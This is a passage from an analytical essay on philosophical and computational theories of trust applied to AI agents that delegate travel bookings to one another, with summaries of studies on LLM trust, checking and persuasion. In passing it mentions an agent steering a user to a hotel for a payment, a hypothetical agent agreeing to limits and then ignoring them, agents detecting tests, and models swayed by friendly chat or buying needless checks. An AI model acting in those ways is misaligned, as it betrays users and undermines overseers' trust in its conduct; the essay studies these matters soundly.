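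Hardin would ask what the agent gains by keeping A as a customer. The agent may gain nothing, but its developer does. Suppose A's future subscription payments are worth £150 to the company, a hotel offers it £30 for her booking, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she finds out and leaves. Steering her to that hotel earns the company £30 and costs it an average of £15 in lost subscription payments. On Hardin's account, A should look at how the company makes its money. If its only income were subscriptions, it would have more reason to serve her well, though she would still be judging the developer rather than the agent.

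Evidence of goodwill is much harder to find. A warm manner is very weak evidence, since developers can train an agent to be warm and have commercial reasons to do so. Researchers might look inside the model for a representation of the user's welfare and check whether altering that representation changes the agent's choices. This would be better evidence, but a critic like Ryan could say that the model was tracking the user's welfare without caring about it. On a goodwill account of trust, behaviour alone probably can't show whether an agent can be trusted.

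Jones's later account gives researchers more to test, because it concerns how a trustee responds to someone counting on it. They could give an agent the same booking in four versions, varying whether the user depends on the trip and whether she will check the agent's work, and count how often it tells her that it couldn't get a refundable fare. An agent that responds to reliance would tell her more often when she depended on the trip, even if it had been told that nobody would check, while an opportunist would tell her less often when nobody would check. Jones applies a similar test to the frightened man and the bully.

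The experimenters would have to convey the user's reliance indirectly, for example through a calendar that shows a festival in Lisbon, because training might have taught the agent to react to phrases such as "I'm counting on you". They would also have to allow for agents that recognise a test. Even if the result were clear, people could still disagree about whether the agent treats A's reliance as a reason or has only learned to produce better work when it detects reliance. Jones might accept the first description if the agent kept responding this way in unfamiliar cases. McGeer and Pettit would also ask whether A could properly hold the agent to responding this way.

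For Hawley, the evidence that an agent can be trusted would be a record of commitments kept. Testers could write down what an agent undertakes to do before each task and compare this with a log of what it did. They could also check whether it turns down tasks it can't manage, as she thinks a trustworthy person would. GPT-6.1 Astra would have done badly on these tests if it had agreed to limits and then ignored them. But the record is evidence of trustworthiness in Hawley's sense only if the agent's undertakings are real commitments, and her critics and defenders could argue about that at length, as they have about the sailors.

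When a company offers the agent to the public, the commitment may belong to the company. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal disagreed. On Hawley's account, the passenger could have trusted the airline to honour what its chatbot told him without supposing that the chatbot had promised him anything.

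## Trust among agents that delegate to one another

Suppose A asks a planning agent to arrange four days in Lisbon. The planning agent asks a search agent to find flights and a hotel. The search agent passes its choice to a booking agent, which reserves the seats and the room and asks a payment agent to charge A's card. A has dealt only with the first of these four AI agents. Computer scientists call such a group a multi-agent system. They were writing theories of trust for these systems by the 1990s, because an agent that hands over a task has to choose which agent to give it to.

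### Able, willing and needed

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone set out an influential theory of trust in 1998. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) summarises it as a set of beliefs that the trustor holds in relation to a goal. For example, A wants to spend four days in Lisbon. She has competence trust in B if she believes he can arrange the trip, and disposition trust if she believes he is willing to. Before she delegates the trip to him, she must also believe that she depends on him for it. Her dependence is strong if she can't get to Lisbon without his help, and weak if she could book the trip herself but would be better off leaving it to him.

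In Tallant's example, Ethel thinks Alice would water her plants but asks Alistair instead. Ethel believes that Alice is able and willing, but doesn't depend on Alice. If trust also required Ethel to believe that she depends on Alice, she wouldn't trust her, which seems wrong. Huang and colleagues separate dependence from the other two beliefs and connect it with the decision to delegate, which fits the case better.

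*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theory also distinguishes what the trustee does from what the trustor wants. A has to believe that B will book the trip and that the booking will get her what she wants. When the festival was cancelled, B was still as able and willing to book the trip, but a booking would no longer have got A what she wanted.

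None of these conditions concerns B's motive, so the theory is closer to Gambetta's than to Baier's. This makes it easy to apply to software. A planning agent can store one estimate of whether a search agent can find cheap fares and another of whether it will, without storing anything about its motive. Huang and colleagues built a formal logic from these ideas that can express, for example, that one agent will eventually trust another, with at least a given probability, to complete a task. They proved that no algorithm can check every such statement, because an agent's beliefs depend on its whole history, but algorithms can check some restricted kinds.

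### Trust after verification

A delivery vehicle that has never failed may still fail today because its battery is low. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, use this example to argue that a good record isn't enough. On their account of "actual trust", one agent trusts another with a task only if it can verify that the other is currently able to do it and committed to doing it.

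Ability alone isn't enough, because a fully charged vehicle nearby may already be committed to someone else for the afternoon. An agent usually can't inspect another agent's intentions, and Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah think it shouldn't expect to, for reasons of privacy and good design. They therefore use publicly announced commitments instead of intentions. This replaces Castelfranchi and Falcone's willingness with something closer to Hawley's commitment, but an agent may still break a public commitment.

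The model, written in a mathematical language called Event-B, first records which agents can do which tasks, then whose abilities each trustor knows about, and finally who has made which commitments. A software tool can prove that the model lists an agent as trusted only if the agent meets all the conditions. The proof covers only the model, so it will still be correct if a faulty battery gauge causes the model to list the vehicle as able to deliver when it isn't.

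Verified trust therefore leaves the trustor vulnerable. Suppose the planning agent verifies at noon that a booking agent can reach the airline's system and has publicly committed to reserving A's seats by one o'clock. The airline's system has a 2 per cent chance of going down before then, and the booking agent has a 5 per cent chance of dropping the job for one that pays more. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. To remove the remaining 7 per cent risk, the planning agent would have to verify everything that could affect the booking until the seats were reserved. It would then have a guarantee, and on McLeod's account it would no longer need to trust.

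This account is too strict as a general account of trust. The visitor who asks a stranger for directions can't verify that he knows the way, yet she seems to trust him. The account makes more sense as a rule for when a machine may hand over a task on someone else's behalf.

### Marsh's threshold

In his doctoral thesis of 1994, Stephen Marsh gave a formula that a program could use to decide whether to rely on another agent. It starts from the agent's general trust in the other, T, and multiplies this by the usefulness of the task, U, and its importance, I. The product is the agent's situational trust. The agent cooperates if this exceeds a cooperation threshold, which rises with the perceived risk, R, and falls with the other agent's perceived competence, C:

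U × I × T > (R × I) / (C + T)

Suppose the planning agent scores the usefulness of a search at 0.9, its importance at 0.8 and its general trust in the search agent at 0.7. Its situational trust is then about 0.50. If it scores the risk at 0.5 and the search agent's competence at 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, so it delegates the search. For a payment, it might score the risk at 0.9 and the other agent's competence at 0.3. With the other scores unchanged, the threshold rises to 0.72, so it should keep the task or find another agent.

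Marsh's formula usefully treats competence as a separate quantity, but it is odd in two ways. Importance appears on both sides and cancels out, so it never affects the decision. The formula also adds competence to general trust instead of multiplying them, so an agent with a general trust of 0.9 in another would hand it a task with a usefulness of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 even if it rated the other's competence at zero. The earlier product of ability and willingness avoids this problem because it is zero whenever ability is zero.

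### Three links at 0.9

Suppose the search agent, the booking agent and the payment agent each do their part properly 90 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. By the earlier decision rule, A needs a probability above 0.8, so she could sensibly rely on any one of these agents but not on all three in a row. For the whole chain to reach 0.8, each agent's probability of success would have to be about 0.93 in a chain of three and about 0.96 in a chain of six.

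However, the failures may not be independent. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, note that developers commonly use the same model for every agent in a system because it is simpler to manage. Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If A writes that she wants to leave on 6/5, meaning the sixth of May, a model that reads it as the fifth of June is likely to do so in all three roles.

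The whole chain is more likely to succeed when the agents fail on the same requests. If all three fail on the same tenth of requests, the chance of success is 0.9, compared with 0.73 if they fail independently. But shared failures also make the agents much worse at catching one another's mistakes. Suppose the booking agent rereads A's request to check the search agent's dates. If each misreads one request in ten independently, both are wrong in only 1 case in 100. If they misread the same requests, both are wrong in 10 cases in 100, and the check catches nothing.

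A shared fault can also affect many people at once. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that too little variety among the agents that take on tasks makes their failures more correlated and could lead to cascading disruptions. For example, an update that garbles dates could strand a thousand travellers on the same day if their agents all use one model, but only some of them if the agents use different models.

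### Why trust does not pass along the chain

Suppose A trusts the planning agent, which trusts the search agent, and so on down to the booking agent, which trusts the payment agent. It doesn't follow that A trusts the payment agent, or that she should. The booking agent trusts it to charge the right amount, but A also needs it to keep her card number safe, and it might be excellent at charging correctly but careless with card numbers. The booking agent may also have evidence from thousands of payments, while A doesn't know that the payment agent exists.

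A chain can also fail A when every link works. She tells the planning agent that she wants to spend less than £900 and hates early flights. The planning agent asks the search agent for the cheapest trip under £900, and it finds one that leaves at five in the morning. The booking agent receives only a flight number and reserves the seat. Each agent did what the previous one asked, so the success rate at each link could be 100 per cent, but the planning agent didn't pass on what A said about early flights.

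Tomašev and colleagues describe this danger with a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. In a long chain, agents with a wide zone pass small misunderstandings along, each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous. That would help with the early flight, but if every agent in the chain sent A a question about every booking, delegating the trip would save her little work.

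Trusting someone to do a task differs from trusting someone to recommend who should do it. In 2005, Audun Jøsang and Simon Pope called the first functional trust and the second referral trust. A may trust her neighbour to recommend a good mechanic without trusting him to repair her brakes. She may also trust the mechanic to repair them without trusting his opinion of other mechanics. On their view, a chain of recommendations can give A a reason to trust the person at the end only if every link before the last is referral trust, the last is functional trust, and all the links concern the same purpose.

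In Jøsang's mathematics, each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the planning agent's opinion of the search agent as a recommender is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The search agent recommends a booking agent, and its opinion of the booking agent is 0.9 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty. The planning agent multiplies the search agent's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and counts everything else as uncertainty. Its opinion of the booking agent is then 0.72 belief, 0.04 disbelief and 0.24 uncertainty.

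The recommendation now carries less weight, but disbelief has fallen along with belief. This seems right, because a bad recommender's praise is no evidence that a booking agent is bad. The planning agent is left uncertain, neither trusting nor distrusting the booking agent.

### Promises through a go-between

Mark Burgess's promise theory gives another reason why trust doesn't pass along a chain. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of software for managing data centres. Its basic rule is that no agent may promise anything on behalf of another (Burgess 2026, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*). The booking agent therefore can't promise A that the payment will go through, but it can promise to reserve her seats if the payment agent pays, and to tell her that it is relying on a payment agent.

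Burgess works out that delivering a book from a shop to a customer through one go-between, a courier, takes six sets of promises. The shop promises the customer that it will deliver the book with the courier's help, and promises the courier that it will hand the book over. The courier promises the shop that it will accept and deliver the book, and promises the customer that it will deliver whatever the shop hands over. The customer promises both of them to accept the delivery. People rarely notice these promises because contracts and habits cover most of them.

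A's chain lacks many of the corresponding promises. The payment agent has promised something to the booking agent but nothing to A. On Hawley's account, A could still trust the payment agent, just as a parent could trust a friend's promise to drive the daughter home. But unlike the parent, who knew about the promise, A would first have to find out what the payment agent had promised to do.

Burgess also holds that the receiving agent bears the risk. If a supplier fails, he says, the agent that depended on it should blame only its own policy, since it could have arranged a second supplier. He applies this to people too, saying it doesn't help to blame a chatbot for a bad answer. This is sensible advice for engineers, who should plan for failures. It is less convincing as a view about blame, which Burgess treats as a separate, moral question. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed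 could perhaps have checked elsewhere, but the tribunal still found that the airline owed him money.

Reliance passes along the chain even though trust doesn't. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who approves a software design written by one agent and never rereads it. A second agent then writes code based on the design. The developer now relies on the first agent through the second, and the whole program may depend on an assumption that did no harm while the design was under discussion. The paper's title refers to a lecture in which Ken Thompson pointed out that anyone who runs a program also relies on the tools that produced it. Similarly, A relies on the payment agent from the moment the booking agent calls it, whether or not she has any attitude towards it.

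### Delegating without trust

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as splitting up a job and also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear limits. They suggest avoiding the need for trust where possible. If the delegating agent can easily check the result, as with a mathematical proof, it can delegate to almost anyone, which they call "trustless" delegation. If a task is too hard to check, they propose dividing it into smaller tasks until each can be checked.

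This works for parts of A's trip. Any agent can check whether the total is below £900 and the dates are right, but it is harder to check whether the hotel is pleasant. The planning agent could replace "pleasant" with a guest rating above 8 and no main road within 200 metres, but it might then get a well-rated hotel above a nightclub. As in Baier's example of the sealed mailboxes, part of the task still requires discretion, and A has to trust some agent with it or make the choice herself.

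They also recommend stricter limits for actions that an agent can't undo. A bad search wastes a few seconds, while a non-refundable payment may cost £900, so the payment agent should have less freedom than the search agent. An agent should also consider how much effort delegating takes. It can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, use an agent it already trusts, or try a new one. If the task is small, negotiating and checking may take more effort than the task is worth.

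When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell incompetence from malice, because the delegating agent sees little of how the other did the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose compulsory audit records to help with this. The records would be useful for the same reason that A needed to know whether B was muddled or half-hearted. But their paper is a design for future systems and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the records would settle the question.

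### Trust between copies of a model

In 2025, Buyl and colleagues tested whether a copy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 could win the trust of another copy of the same model. In some versions, the two copies first had a short friendly chat. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written themselves, or told the trusting copy that it had an existing relationship with the other, such as a long collaboration.

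They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-item questionnaire adapted from a scale that psychologists use for people in close relationships. The second was a set of 36 investment games with budgets of up to $100,000. In the third, the partner argued against the model's usual answers on 434 contentious questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and on 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

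Friendly conversation made GPT-4o and Gemini report much more trust in their partners on a questionnaire, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. In investment games, the methods for building trust worked mainly on Gemini, and some made DeepSeek invest less when the stakes were high. All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner used the same arguments each time. The methods that most increased trust on the questionnaire were not the ones that most increased it in behaviour. Correlations between the questionnaire and the other measures were either weak or strongly negative.

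Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking a model whether it trusts another may be misleading. They suspect the questionnaire partly measured sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The persuasion result is more worrying, because the friendly chat had nothing to do with the questions and gave the trusting copy no evidence that its partner knew anything about the moon.

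The study doesn't separate competence from willingness, though its measures probably depend on them to different degrees. In an investment game, the partner can obviously return the money, so only its willingness is in doubt. In an argument about the moon, it matters more whether the partner knows the answer. This could be one reason the measures disagree, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

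### Trust as checking less

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much an agent would pay to check its partner's work. Burgess similarly thinks the purpose of trust is to save the effort of checking. In Chen's game, four agents try to escape from a room by combining the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each knows only its own puzzle and can spend one of its four coins to check another's. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is dangerous too. The same model played three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth.

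Some models check more than others whoever their partner is. To allow for this, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. The difference shows how much less the model checks once its partners have proved reliable:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with reliable partner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
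| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash went on checking almost everything. In the versions of the game where the scripted agent sometimes gave wrong answers, 99 per cent of Flash's deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible isn't a safe policy. That is right where delay is harmful, as the game was designed to make it, but A can usually wait another minute for her hotel.

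The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet later aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the scripted agent when that agent had failed in the first two games, but only 24 per cent when it had failed in games 1 and 5, although the second failure was then more recent. Two failures in a row can be a sign of a lasting fault, so Sonnet's reaction isn't obviously a mistake.

Chen describes this measure of trust as separable from competence, but the competence in question is the checking agent's own knowledge. Already knowing the answer can't be the reason an agent skips a check, so an agent that checks less must be relying on its partner. The measure doesn't separate the partner's competence from its willingness. The scripted agent's wrong answers could have come from bad arithmetic or from sabotage, and the other agents had no way to tell which. The samples were also small, with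 5 runs per model in the reliable condition and 10 in each of the other conditions.

### Acting on the evidence

An agent can respond to evidence about its partner and still make a poor decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to rely on, check, help or replace imperfect partners. Each scenario involved three decisions and stated all the costs and rules, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 per cent of the scenarios, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 per cent.

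Many errors came from unnecessary tests. A test is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does next and the expected saving is greater than the fee. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to test neither partner. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the unnecessary tests, 61 out of 108, would have been useless even if they had been free.

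Some models were also bad at learning about partners by working with them. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was slightly more expensive but would show which partner was reliable. Sol took it every time, while Sonnet took it once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Yet Sonnet bought the same kind of information in all seven comparable scenarios that offered it as an explicit audit.

In some scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities they should have worked out from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Even if trust is an estimate of how likely a partner is to succeed, having the right estimate isn't enough if an agent can't work out what to do with it.

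Most of the scenarios describe how reliable partners are without saying whether failures come from inability or unwillingness. A few come closer to making this distinction. In one of them, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewarded good performance after a partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure. Their choices changed with the evidence, but they chose too much protection in both cases. A performance contract is a remedy for unwillingness, but the comparison doesn't test whether the models would choose differently for a partner that was trying hard and couldn't do the work.

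Debnath and colleagues did ask models to judge competence and willingness separately, but in two people. They gave GPT-4o a series of invented conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. After the student missed a second deadline, the model judged that the professor's trust in the student's competence was fragile, although both were still willing to improve matters. Models can therefore apply the distinction in words, but Buyl and colleagues' findings about questionnaires make this weak evidence that they would act on it when choosing a partner.

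A better test would use two partners that fail equally often for different reasons. One could fail on difficult fares regardless of pay, and the other could fail whenever a rival job paid more. The trusting agent could spend its budget on better instructions for its partner or on a bonus. An agent that tracked only reliability would treat the two partners alike, while one that separated competence from willingness would instruct the first and offer the second a bonus.

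### Who is vulnerable

If the booking agent relies on the payment agent, and the payment agent charges A's card for the wrong hotel, A loses the money. A trustor has to be vulnerable, so who counts as the trustor depends on whether the vulnerable party is the booking agent or A, the person it was acting for.

When a person's agent relies on another agent, one reason to say the person is doing the trusting is that she bears the loss. The agent booking her holiday has no money or holiday of its own to lose. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 of her money for a fixed period. She can withdraw the permission early, and she remains the accountable owner. The limit caps what she can lose, but it doesn't control which other agents hers relies on. If her agent buys shares because another agent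 gave it a false price, Alice could lose $50,000 through an agent she has never heard of. She might also have to answer for any harm her agent did to others.

The delegating agent is arguably vulnerable itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone define dependence in relation to the trustor's goal, and the booking agent's goal fails if the payment agent fails. In Chen's game, an agent that accepted a wrong answer could be eliminated and score nothing. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to compensate agents for cancelled tasks and penalise them for breaking the terms, so an agent with its own budget and reputation could lose both. Another agent can also manipulate the agent, as in the persuasion experiments, even if somebody else bears the consequences.

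Failing to reach a goal probably doesn't make an agent worse off. A thermostat that can't keep a draughty room warm fails to reach its goal, but nobody thinks it suffers a loss. The budget an agent loses belongs to its owner, and the agent's reputation matters mainly to those who earn money from it. This would change if some AI systems had interests of their own. If vulnerability means exposure to loss, the person in these examples is more plausibly the vulnerable party than the agents are. She is also the one who could reasonably feel betrayed, though probably by a company rather than by the payment agent.

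When B acts for A, they are both vulnerable. If he trusts a dishonest hotel with her money, she loses her trip and he may lose a friend, which gives him a reason to be careful. An AI agent has no such stake, so its developers have to design it to be careful. Suppose they score the booking agent +1 for a completed booking and −1 for a failed one. By the decision rule, it should rely on any payment agent with a success rate above 0.5. A, who stands to gain 20 or lose 80, would want at least 0.8. If the only payment agent available has a success rate of 0.7, the booking agent should go ahead according to its own scoring, but A would rather it stopped.

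Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and Tomašev and colleagues expect it to become more complicated when agents act for many different people and companies. Here the problem arises because the booking agent's score leaves out most of what A stands to lose, not because the agent has a hidden motive. The developers could align it with her by scoring it on her gains and losses instead, but these differ from person to person and from trip to trip. The planning agent could ask A how bad a botched trip would be, but her answer would affect the choice of payment agent only if the planning agent and the search agent both passed it on with her request.
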